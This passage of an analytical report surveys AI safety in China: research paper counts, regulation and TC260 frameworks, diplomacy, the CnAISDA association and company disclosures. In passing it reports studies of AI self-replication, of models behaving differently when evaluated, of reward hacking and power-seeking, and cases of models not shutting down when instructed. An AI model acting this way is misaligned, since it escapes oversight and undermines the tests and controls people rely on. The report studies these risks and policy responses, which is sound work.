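| Citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |

The Chinese total comes to about 94 articles a month over the six years, more than five times the 18 a month that Concordia AI counted in 2024. Most of the difference must come from different definitions. But ETO's figures also show strong growth in Chinese work, and they include research on small models, so it is less likely that Concordia AI's upward trend comes entirely from researchers moving to larger models.

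ETO's data are also a better guide to quality than the award counts. About 13.5% of the Chinese articles are among the most cited, compared with 13.9% of the American ones. American articles still have more citations on average, probably because a few from companies such as Google are cited very heavily. Tsinghua University has more articles in the most-cited group than any other organisation in the world, with 145 compared with 126 for Carnegie Mellon University. Citations measure attention from other researchers rather than reduction in risk, but these are at least citations of safety articles.

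Chinese institutions now produce more than a third of the world's AI publications, but only 12% of the safety articles in ETO's count. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, also finds that Chinese authors tend to be less common in safety than in AI research overall. The missing Chinese-language articles could explain some of this difference.

Across the world, safety articles grew by 312% in those years but still made up only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too. Concordia AI's monthly figures don't include the total number of AI papers. A sevenfold rise in safety papers would increase their share if Chinese work on large models had only doubled since 2023, but not if that work had also grown sevenfold.

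The two counts also differ on companies. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are among the ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's statistics, but ByteDance is not. If the two private laboratories on Concordia AI's list of May 2024 were ByteDance and Microsoft, then Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had no key groups. Both results can be right, because a big company may publish many articles on privacy, fraud detection or the reliability of small models without any of its senior researchers guiding three papers on frontier safety.

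ETO's figures are also inconsistent between releases. American organisations contributed to 30% of about 45,000 articles in the count for 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500, but to only 11,829 in the count for 2019 to 2024. The later count should be higher because the field was growing, so ETO must have changed its data or its method. It would therefore be a mistake to infer a trend by comparing releases.

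### Why researchers write safety papers

Even a perfect count would not show why researchers did the work, because they could spend years on alignment or robustness without thinking about catastrophic risks. Alignment, the largest class in the 2024 edition, includes methods that make a chatbot follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. A company needs those methods to sell its product, and in China it also needs them to satisfy content regulators. Robustness research protects commercial services from misuse.

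Commercial motives are a less convincing explanation for some other papers. There is little money in testing whether a model seeks power, as the Tianjin test suite does. In the sample that Labenz read out on The Cognitive Revolution, one paper from 2024 claims that AI systems have already crossed the "red line" of being able to copy themselves. Another, from 2025, examines whether models behave differently when they are being evaluated. A third, with Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab as last author, is about making AI resistant and resilient as the world changes. Its opening paragraph cites a Western proposal for AI systems with safety guarantees. Papers like these are better evidence of concern about frontier risk than the monthly total, which also includes studies of watermarks and deepfake detection.

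Labenz thought that nearly every paper in his sample had a close American counterpart, but he chose the sample mostly by title and said of one paper that he had not studied it and could not critique it. He saw more direct evidence in July 2026 at the opening of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where researchers presented their own work on slides that credited METR, Apollo Research and other Western safety organisations as inspiration. The Chinese researchers he met clearly knew the Western field well and wanted to be part of it. It is harder to say whether they had reached the same worries independently or had taken up subjects already prominent abroad.

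The number of papers can grow without the profession growing. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese graduates who care about AI risk are still expected to find an ordinary job eventually, and that few positions exist outside poorly funded doctoral study. Students do much of the work on university papers and are usually listed near the front of the author list. Many of them may leave the subject after graduating, while the professor, listed last, stays and recruits new students. This turnover would not change which groups count as key groups under Concordia AI's rule.

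## Laws, standards and policy documents

Concordia AI also collects Chinese laws, standards and policy papers, because regulators can require companies to test their models for power-seeking and academics who publish on the subject cannot. These documents vary greatly in how binding they are, so the same concern about AI matters far more in a binding regulation than in a think tank's report.

### The five layers of policy

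In the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse sort domestic policy into five layers. Ng says the layers range from harder measures, such as binding regulations, to softer ones, such as voluntary standards.

- National guidance consists of speeches, work reports and resolutions from the top of the Party and the government. It sets priorities for the officials below but seldom tells a company what to do.
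- National regulations and policies include the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services. Zhou, Ng and Tse also put weaker material here, such as research grants and think-tank papers.
- Science and technology ethics covers reviews of research for ethical problems. China created national reviews for AI in 2023, but the 2024 edition found little information on how companies and research institutions carried them out, so their practical force is hard to judge.
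- Voluntary standards are technical documents from bodies such as TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. A company may ignore them in principle, but regulators can use them to decide whether it has met a binding rule.
- Local government action means the policies of provinces and cities. Most of these promote AI development, though the central government often tries out a policy locally before adopting it nationwide.

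### The generative AI registry

The 2023 edition found that China already had strong tools for controlling AI, including an algorithm registry and security reviews, but that regulators had not yet used them against frontier risks. The 2024 edition reported no new binding rules on frontier AI.

The main tool is the registration system for generative AI, which regulators set up under interim measures of July 2023. Concordia AI writes that it resembles licensing. Before offering a chatbot or image generator to the public, a company must assess the model's safety and security, partly by running it against a bank of test questions, and give the cyberspace regulators access so they can check its performance. Both the provincial and the national regulator must approve.

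Baidu, Zhipu AI and ByteDance registered the first models on 31 August 2023. By March 2024, companies had registered at least 117 generative AI products and more than 900 algorithms for deepfakes and other synthetic media. According to Concordia AI, companies had registered 302 generative AI products by the end of 2024, including 238 that year.

These totals show that regulators can examine hundreds of products before launch. But the reviews cover forbidden content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so registration does not show that anyone has checked whether a model could help make a weapon.

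Ng argues that regulators could redirect the system if they became worried about biological weapons, by asking developers to add a test for that risk to the safety assessment they already submit. This is plausible because the legal requirement and the access to models already exist. Regulators would still need a reliable test and people qualified to judge the results. They would also miss models that a company uses only internally, since the duty to register applies to services for the public.

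Zhou, Ng and Tse acknowledge that registration imposes costs that companies face in few other countries. But regulators had relaxed the interim measures after industry criticised a restrictive first draft. Zhou, Ng and Tse take this as a sign that the government wanted more capable models as well as controls on them.

### Drafts of a national AI law

Unlike the registry, a national AI law could regulate developers directly. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, and Chinese legal scholars soon began writing their own versions. Experts led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023 and a second version in April 2024. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, led a separate draft, published in March 2024. Officials from the legislature, the internet regulator and two ministries attended a discussion of that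 draft.

Both drafts mainly promote AI development, but they also contain special requirements for models above a certain size. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists several other provisions that appear in the drafts:

- licences for models with certain risky profiles
- a new government agency for AI
- tax credits for safety research or equipment
- a provision on aligning the values of AGI with those of people
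- financial penalties for developers who break the rules

The drafters did not specify the size threshold that would determine how many companies faced the special requirements. They also included exemptions from liability for open-source AI. Depending on the final wording, a developer might face oversight before releasing a large open model but not be liable if someone later used it to cause harm.

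None of this is law. In May 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law as under preparation, but two months later an official of the legislature suggested using existing rules flexibly and making smaller changes first. The legislative plans for 2025 still mentioned AI, though Concordia AI judged that they did not prioritize a comprehensive law. The revised Cybersecurity Law has an article on AI, but according to *AI Safety in China #23* it adds no binding duties for developers.

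Scholars have continued to produce drafts, and Concordia AI's newsletter was still covering new ones in autumn 2026. The drafts show what some Chinese lawyers want. They are much weaker evidence of government policy, especially since Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds that academic debate about AI governance seems to have had limited influence on policymaking.

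### Leaders, grants and provinces in the 2024 edition

Zhou, Ng and Tse found that top leaders gave little attention to frontier safety in early 2024. The premier's yearly work report announced an "AI+" initiative to spread AI applications but did not mention AGI or large models. When the premier visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the public materials mentioned safety only briefly, on the academy's own slide. The science minister wrote in an essay that "development is the greatest security", though he also supported work on AI ethics and international cooperation.

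Security officials were more vocal, but mostly about dangers other than loss of control. The Ministry of State Security wrote about data theft, cyberattacks and the use of chatbots in "public opinion warfare". An engineer at a body under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, wrote in an article that loss of control of AI could threaten humanity's existence. But the article was mainly about generative AI's threat to political, military and economic security.

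Research grants are a different kind of evidence, because the state has to spend money on them. The National Natural Science Foundation of China had begun accepting applications for its first projects on value alignment. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists three relevant calls for proposals.

| Funding | Share of research directions related to safety | Safety subjects covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
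| 3 million RMB in total (about $400,000) | 2 of 6 | Value and safety alignment of large models; automated evaluation |
| 20 million RMB in total (about $2.8 million) | 1 of 11 | Data poisoning, backdoors, adversarial attacks, fairness and reliability |
| 2.6 million RMB per project (about $360,000), with China Unicom | 1 of 19 | Speech synthesis models, including value alignment and bias |

Only part of the money in these calls was for safety. If the foundation divided it evenly among research directions, safety would receive about 1 million RMB from the 3 million call and 1.8 million from the 20 million call, a total of less than $400,000. The foundation had also made calls similar to the larger one in 2022 and 2023, so only part of this funding was new. The grants show that Chinese scientists could by then seek state funding for research on value alignment, though the amounts were very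 small.

Local governments mainly wanted to attract and support AI developers. Ng counted six provincial-level governments with policies on AGI or large models, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, China's three main AI hubs. Safety measures in local policies included testing models, warning of risks early, promoting alignment and supervising models before deployment. Zhou, Ng and Tse thought these measures could foreshadow national policy.

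Some local plans led to new institutions. Shanghai set up a laboratory for AI safety and governance in July 2024, and Beijing set up a similar body in September. But when Concordia AI reviewed the year, it had found no news about the Shanghai laboratory's work since its launch.

### The TC260 document of February 2024

In February 2024, TC260 published security requirements for generative AI that gave companies much more exact instructions. The document is voluntary in form, but a company that wants to launch a chatbot would find it hard to ignore, because companies use it to carry out the assessment they need for registration.

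Most of the document is about content. TC260 sorts the risks into five main categories, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. It sets requirements for the source and content of training data and for the model's output.

The check on training data shows how precise these rules are. The assessor checks at least 4,000 samples from the data, and at least 96% must comply, so no more than 160 out of 4,000 may fail. If the samples are random, the margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points, even for an enormous dataset. A dataset in which 97% of the material complies will therefore almost always pass, and one at 95% will almost always fail. Inspectors can still disagree about whether a particular text is acceptable, but the rules specify the minimum sample size and pass rate.

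TC260 also asks providers to pay close attention to long-term risks. It lists deception, self-replication, self-modification and the use of AI for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons. These are frontier risks, but the document contains no tests or specific measures for any of them, so a company could ignore this passage and still meet every numerical requirement.

A comparable rule on self-replication would need much more detail. TC260 would have to define what counts as a copy, for example whether a model must move its weights to another computer and start running there. It would also have to decide which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and how many of them may succeed before it fails the test.

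A 96% pass mark would be a poor choice for dangerous knowledge. A model that refused 96% of requests for help with a weapon would still answer one in 25. If each attempt were independent, someone who asked 25 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one useful answer.

The 2024 edition calls the document China's first national standard on generative AI security. In later work, Ng and Concordia AI describe it more cautiously as a technical document that TC260 was turning into a national standard, which would have more authority. The first draft of that standard, from May 2024, did not specify the long-term risks. Concordia AI reads the final 2025 standards as covering only current harms, so the text seems to have lost its reference to frontier risks by the time it became a national standard.

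### A scale from mention to binding duty

The difference between the two parts of the February 2024 document suggests a way to compare policies. A policy can deal with a frontier risk at any of four levels:

1. Mention: the authors name the risk.
2. Stated priority: an official body commits itself to work on the risk, or tells others to do so.
3. Concrete test: there is a procedure that a developer can pass or fail.
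4. Binding duty: a developer must by law pass the test or take a specific precaution.

The February 2024 document urges companies to watch for self-replication, but on this scale that counts only as a mention. Its content rules are concrete tests, and the registration system makes them close to binding. The scale therefore has to be applied separately to each risk a document covers, because otherwise strict rules on censorship would make a document seem equally strict on biological weapons.

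### National guidance and standards after May 2024

In July 2024, the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets long-term policy, issued an ambiguous call for AI safety oversight. The official study materials, which Ng reports Xi Jinping helped edit, give some idea of how seriously leaders took it. They call for forward-looking prevention of risks and group AI safety with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. They also refer favourably to EU legislation on AI and to the international safety summits.

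TC260 took up some of these concerns in September 2024, when it presented its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) as a way to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. The framework, which is neither a regulation nor a formal standard, covers biological and cyber misuse and loss of control. It recommends sharing information about safety incidents and doing research on explaining AI systems.

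In January 2025, TC260 published a draft list of standards it might develop, including some on loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Concordia AI took this as an early sign that officials were acting on the Third Plenum, though TC260 still had to write the standards.

The think tank CAICT wrote about frontier risks earlier than TC260 did. In a November 2023 paper on large models, it noted that loss of control could be catastrophic and recommended aligning models through human feedback, though it devoted more space to information security and fake information. Four reports in late 2024 covered loss of control and weapons misuse. But in 2025, CAICT ranked the risks in a longer report and gave loss of control from AGI a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI presents this as CAICT acknowledging the risk but deciding to put others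 first.

A large number of Chinese policy papers discussing loss of control would not necessarily mean that the problem is a policy priority. Each of these papers would add to the count, but the most detailed one, CAICT's, advises the government to work on other problems first.

### Versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework

TC260 has issued a new version of its framework every September since 2024. Geopolitechs argues that these updates let the internet regulator keep its influence over AI without rushing out new binding laws. Concordia AI's 2025 and 2026 editions both came out in July, so the latest framework each one covered was about ten months old.

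Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. It keeps the first version's general structure but adds five risk levels, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Grading allows stricter measures for more dangerous systems, but a company still needs to know how to assign its model a level and what that level requires.

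TC260 described some of the new risks much better than the remedies. For example, it warned that open-source models could make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds the proposed response unsatisfying because it amounts to telling developers to do more to assess how flaws spread from one model to another. But it considers the acknowledgement of this risk a significant development.

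TC260 also has a new working group on AI safety, led by Zhou Bowen. Its vice-chairs are Wei Kai of CAICT and others from the national computer emergency response team, a police research institute and a state centre for testing information security. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring whether countries could recognise one another's safety tests.

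The committee's priorities for the year, published four days later, were more practical. According to Concordia AI, they included agent safety, model safeguards, risk grading and services that imitate people. Zhou's position gives frontier safety researchers a way to take part in writing standards, but most of his vice-chairs come from institutions that deal with security.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee prepared it under the guidance of the internet regulator, together with research institutes and companies. The most detailed description in the press comes from OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary. It describes a separate set of controls for AI agents:

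- Each agent has its own identity and only the permissions it needs.
- A person approves high-risk operations.
- When an organisation retires an agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and removes any processes that are still running.

The new framework sets out specific precautions against an agent that acts outside its task, such as giving the agent an identity and requiring human approval. An auditor could check whether a company had taken them. This is a clear advance on the February 2024 document, which only told companies to watch for long-term risks. The new framework also discusses cases in which models did not shut down when instructed to.

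OhmyNews calls version 3.0 of the framework a practical manual and lists five-level risk grading among its additions, but SESEC had already described five levels in version 2.0. TC260 defines safety risks broadly, including illegal information that threatens the state's ideology and foreign export controls that disrupt the supply of technology.

Officials describe an incomplete testing system. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet CNR, Li Yangchun of a state cyberspace institute says the framework combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the internet regulator, says China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. His centre helped to prepare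 the framework, so his statement is good evidence that important tests were still missing when the framework came out.

### Which policies have moved up the scale

Only the provisions on frontier risk count in the placings below. The third column gives the edition whose period covers each document.

| Document | Date | Edition | Provisions on frontier risk | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
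| Interim measures on generative AI | July 2023 | 2023 | None specific, though regulators could redirect the registry | None |
| CAICT paper on large models | November 2023 | 2024 | Warns of loss of control and recommends alignment | Mention |
| TC260 generative AI document | February 2024 | 2024 | Lists long-term risks without measures | Mention |
| Expert drafts of an AI law | August 2023 to April 2024 | 2023 and 2024 | Oversight of large models and alignment of AGI | Proposal for a binding duty |
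| Third Plenum resolution | July 2024 | 2025 | Calls for AI safety oversight | Stated priority, if "safety" includes frontier risk |
| Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | 2025 | Covers misuse and loss of control; recommends research | Stated priority |
| National standards on AI security | 2025 | 2025 | Deal with current harms | None |
| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | 2026 | Adds risk levels, with vague remedies for open-source misuse | Stated priority |
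| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | 2026 | Tells developers to detect and stop improper behaviour | Stated priority, close to a binding duty |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | None yet | Specific controls on agents | Stated priority, close to a concrete test |

Chinese policy on loss of control has moved closer to imposing duties, mainly where it concerns agents. The internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued the May 2026 policy. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, says the policy identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers have to improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. The requirement for developers is close to a duty, but it is hard to enforce unless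 someone defines how much improvement is enough.

Policy on biological and chemical misuse has advanced much less. TC260 listed this misuse in February 2024 and covered biological misuse again in its first framework, but none of these policies is known to include a test for whether a model gives dangerous help. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to risks where AI and biology meet, as well as to loss of control. The regulator can make binding rules, but here it only mentioned the risks.

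Controls on agents may have advanced faster because they also solve ordinary problems. Limiting an agent's permissions makes it less likely to escape human control, and also less likely to leak customer data or make an unauthorised payment. Regulators can support such limits without believing that AI threatens humanity. Tests of whether AI can help with biological weapons have fewer everyday benefits and need scarce expertise.

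China has also kept making binding AI rules on other subjects. In 2026 regulators banned companies from offering virtual partners and similar intimate services to minors. Concordia AI notes that the final rules strengthened child protection but dropped requirements that would have been hard for industry to carry out at scale, much as regulators had softened the generative AI measures in 2023. Unwillingness to regulate AI therefore does not alone explain the lack of binding rules on frontier risk.

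A mandatory national standard on agent safety could be the first of these documents to reach the top of the scale. The Standard reports that China has begun drafting one, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI says it would be the world's first. It would give the controls on agents legal force, but the draft may change considerably before it is final. TC260's technical document of February 2024 included long-term risks that the national standard that followed left out, and industry has twice persuaded regulators to drop or relax difficult requirements.

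## Diplomatic statements and records of international talks

Chinese officials have spoken abroad about frontier AI risks since 2023, though no known Chinese rule requires developers to test their models for such risks. The international chapters of Concordia AI's reports follow this diplomacy through official texts, such as declarations, UN resolutions, joint statements and speeches, and through a database of unofficial talks on AI between Chinese and Western experts.

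### Official texts in the first two editions

On 18 October 2023, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's positions on international cooperation over AI. Concordia AI published the 2023 edition of its report five days later. According to *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), a forum post that reproduces the report's summary, Concordia AI saw the Initiative as a sign that China was working harder to make AI a subject of cooperation. The government had also shown interest in keeping AI under human control and out of extremists' hands. Earlier that year Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, had said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*.

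The 2023 edition also warned that successful cooperation would depend on choosing the right forum, because China clearly preferred to discuss AI under the UN. China still attended the Bletchley Park summit nine days later, and it may have launched the Initiative partly to prepare for that summit. Huang observes in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that the timing helped China set the tone. According to a Xinhua caption in The New Times' *World Insights*, the Chinese delegation promoted the Initiative at the summit.

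By May 2024, Zhou, Ng and Tse had four more developments to report:

- In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which calls for an inclusive global dialogue and more research on frontier AI safety. Vice-minister Wu Zhaohui spoke at the summit about human control of AI and about giving developing countries more of a voice.
- In March 2024, China and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States had initiated. Four sections deal with development and the digital divide. Another covers testing, risk management and the reporting of misuse.
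- On 6 May 2024, China and France issued a joint statement on AI that referred favourably to the Bletchley Declaration. China said it was willing to attend the French AI summit in 2025 and help prepare it.
- China and the United States had agreed to hold government talks on AI. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May, the day the 2024 edition came out.

From these events, Zhou, Ng and Tse inferred a "growing convergence" of views on AI safety among the major powers since early 2023. The comparison may exaggerate the change. In early 2023 there had been no AI safety summit and no General Assembly resolution on AI, so China could not have signed such texts even if its officials had agreed with them.

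### What followed in 2024 to 2026

During the period the 2025 edition covers, much of China's AI diplomacy was about development. China put forward its own UN resolution in July 2024, an action plan in September and a "Group of Friends" of like-minded countries in December. All three concerned capacity building, or helping poorer countries acquire AI skills and technology. Concordia AI saw them as an effort to lead the Global South under the UN framework, in contrast to what China regards as American protectionism. It also noted that China had given few details of how it would carry out these plans.

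AI safety remained a topic in China's diplomacy. In January 2025, one of China's seven top officials warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained competition in AI. The next month, China took part in the AI summit in France, as it had said it would.

During the period covered by the 2026 edition, a government white paper on arms control warned about combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. Concordia AI noted that it did not address AI's role in biological or nuclear threats, or in cyberattacks. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a yearly Chinese event, also proposed a UN-centred framework for frontier AI.

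Two days after Concordia AI released the 2026 edition, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to set up the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Lingua Sinica's *AI Engagement Activity*, the members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil but no major Western economy. The 2023 edition described China's preference for the UN as clear, but the agreement shows that China is also willing to found an organisation of its own.

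### The dialogue database

Diplomats call formal talks between governments Track 1. The Center for Data Innovation's *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* (2024) explains that Track 1.5 dialogues mix officials with outside experts, while Track 2 dialogues involve only unofficial representatives. Participants can try out ideas without committing their governments.

For the 2024 edition, Concordia AI built a database of dialogues between China and Western countries. It found eight since 2022 that focused on AI, two of them mainly about frontier safety and governance. For comparison, China and the United States alone held more than 40 dialogues on all subjects.

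The count appears to treat a series of meetings as one dialogue. For example, *The State of AI Safety in China* describes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series for leading scientists, as a single dialogue that had met twice. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a series on AI and international security in 2019 and had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). A series that met once would count the same as one that met nine times, so the database is a poor measure of the amount of contact.

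Most participants in the talks were experts on foreign policy or the military, with fewer scientists, people from industry, or specialists in fields such as biosecurity. They were well suited to discuss autonomous weapons, which the reports exclude, or how to stop an AI error from setting off a military crisis, but less suited to agree on how to test whether a model could help someone work with pathogens. The talks in 2024 were therefore clearer evidence that the two sides wanted to manage their rivalry than that they shared a worry about frontier AI.

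The longest-running series, the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, fits this interpretation. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that it has survived through "mutual interest, not mutual trust", since both governments recognise that AI could cause unintended escalation. The latest Track 1.5 meeting between China and the US, in Beijing in August 2026, covered AI, trade and political trust, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

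People who join these talks may also be unusually hopeful about them. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports a survey that asked Track 2 participants and specialists in US–China relations which AI topics the governments could usefully discuss. On nearly every topic, the Track 2 participants thought progress was more feasible than the specialists did. Agreement inside a Track 2 meeting may therefore be a poor guide to what either government would accept.

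### What a signature shows

A government's signature is evidence of concern only if worried governments are more likely to sign than unworried ones. By this standard, the UN resolution of March 2024 shows very little about China in particular, because the General Assembly adopted it unanimously. Countries that mainly wanted help with AI development also had good reason to support it.

The Bletchley Declaration is better evidence because it deals directly with frontier AI. The ambiguity of *anquan* also matters less here, since DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the word clearly meant AI safety at the international summits. But signing committed China only to dialogue and research, not to any limit on its own developers. Signing also brought China a benefit, because some people had fiercely opposed inviting it at all, so a government that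 only wanted to be included in the talks would have signed as well.

Another possible motive is to win support among developing countries. Chinese officials' emphasis depends a good deal on the audience. At Bletchley, Wu talked about human control. Five months later, the internet regulator issued a statement on AI cooperation with African countries that was mostly about research, infrastructure and technology transfer, and mentioned the abuse of AI and cyberattacks only briefly. China has put more institutional effort into the capacity-building plans and WAICO than into anything it signed on frontier safety, which suggests that this motive is strong and lasting.

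Some of China's later conduct suggests real concern. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework to help carry out Xi's Initiative, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. A diplomatic text thus led to a domestic document that covered loss of control. But the framework imposed no duties, and the committee also issued it in English, so it served foreign audiences too.

The most specific commitment came in late 2024, when China and the United States agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) describes this more strongly, as an agreement to limit the use of AI in nuclear control systems. Under either description, both governments accepted a principle about their own conduct, which neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the UN resolution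 had called for. The agreement is outside the scope of the reports because its subject is military.

People who sign international statements may be sincere but not have the power to decide what happens at home. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports talks between scientists on catastrophic risks but warns that the Party's political goals tightly constrain individual companies and researchers. "Convergence" fairly describes what China and Western governments were prepared to discuss by 2024, but these texts are much weaker evidence that the governments were equally worried or would act.

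### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a useful test of these explanations because it is an institution whose functions can be compared with those of similar bodies abroad. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, several governments agreed to form a network of such institutes, but China was not among them. It was still not a member when the network first met in San Francisco that November, though some Chinese experts joined individual sessions.

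CnAISDA launched in February 2025 alongside the French summit. DigiChina found that the association's website was only in English and many links did not work. The site named eight member institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, but no director. The association said its purpose was to represent China in dialogue with similar bodies abroad. A website under the same Chinese name had existed since at least September 2024, so the organisers probably had the idea before the San Francisco meeting, though not necessarily before Seoul.

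Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) provide the fullest study in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They conclude that CnAISDA's main function is to represent China abroad and that it does not appear to be set up for substantial work at home, such as independent tests of frontier models. The British and American institutes both test models.

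This fits Singer and colleagues' view that the government probably backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions. A network also allowed the government to join those discussions without choosing one institution over the others or putting new requirements on Chinese developers. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection with AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent industry.

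The experts who built CnAISDA seem to have had different motives from the government. Singer and colleagues describe people who had worried about catastrophic risks for years and wanted common international standards to reduce them. These experts include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. The association benefited both the experts, who needed official support, and the government, which needed credible representatives, so its existence does not show that they shared a concern.

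The lack of a testing role does not prove indifference. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. Three of CnAISDA's members already test models, and some of their tests cover catastrophic risks, such as whether a model can advise on making dangerous chemicals. But Singer and colleagues find that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear, and the association has made no one responsible for checking every leading Chinese model.

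Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence, based on how seriously top leaders discussed frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang opened that conference, and Xi attended the next one and spoke about loss of control. The leadership's attention to safety has clearly grown, whether or not CnAISDA caused it. Commitments have come more slowly, mainly in the controls on AI agents.

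### The US–China AI dialogue

After the Geneva meeting of May 2024, the Chinese and American governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. This was a setback for the "growing convergence" that the 2024 edition had described, but it is not clear that China was responsible. In late 2025, Xi told Donald Trump that the two countries had good prospects for cooperating on AI. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI.

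The Chinese and US governments agreed to a new AI dialogue when Trump visited China in May 2026. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the Chinese announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. Chinese experts outlined a broader agenda that included loss of control, model evaluation and incident reporting, though some wanted to begin with narrow subjects. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University added that China would not accept risk assessments on terms set by the United States alone.

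Before a summit between the US and Chinese presidents, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommended a narrow dialogue combined with strong pressure through export controls. In ChinaTalk's survey, the specialists in US–China relations gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software.

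Bessent said in May that the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but Concordia AI noted on 22 May that China had not confirmed this timetable. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed that the two sides set up channels to communicate about AI incidents. Such channels could provide better evidence than any of the declarations, because a government that reported a serious failure at one of its own companies would be giving a rival information it would normally withhold.

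## Company disclosures and model tests

Most of what outsiders know about safety work inside Chinese AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Concordia AI therefore judges them mainly by what they publish: technical papers on their models, ethics statements, and projects in industry associations. In the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse call the companies' internal practices "largely a black box". From this evidence, readers can't tell whether a company that publishes nothing tests its models carefully or not at all.

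### Alignment training without tests for frontier risks

The 2023 edition found that Chinese developers took a mostly passive approach to frontier risks. The tests they published measured truthfulness and toxic content, which any company with a public chatbot has to care about.

Over the next seven months, three more laboratories explained how they had tried to make new models safe. All three relied on alignment training, and Zhou, Ng and Tse found no tests for frontier risks in any of the laboratories' papers.

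| Laboratory and model | What it described | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shanghai AI Lab, InternLM2 | A new way of training on human feedback, meant to reduce reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the trainers wanted) | Any measure of whether reward hacking fell |
| Zhipu AI, ChatGLM | Human feedback to make models follow users' intentions | Attention to risks beyond harmful, toxic or controversial content |
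| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V2 | Alignment with human values as the final aim | Results on any safety benchmark |

Shanghai AI Lab's omission is the oddest because its researchers published SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark with more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological harm and cyberattacks, at around the same time. The lab could have used these questions to test InternLM2, but it reported mainly on the model's performance. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, said he was working on "superalignment", the problem of aligning AI systems more capable than people, but the company had published no research on it.

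Some big companies wrote about frontier risks at greater length. Alibaba published a report in December 2023, and Tencent published one in January 2024 with a full chapter on value alignment. Zhou, Ng and Tse knew of no earlier major report on the subject from a Chinese laboratory. In April, Baidu's security team wrote about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The team was mostly concerned with China's content rules, though it also discussed how OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for biological misuse. Clearly some people at these companies were following the foreign debate. But a policy team can write such a report without the engineers changing anything, so these reports are weak evidence about the models.

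### Ant Group's claim about its staff

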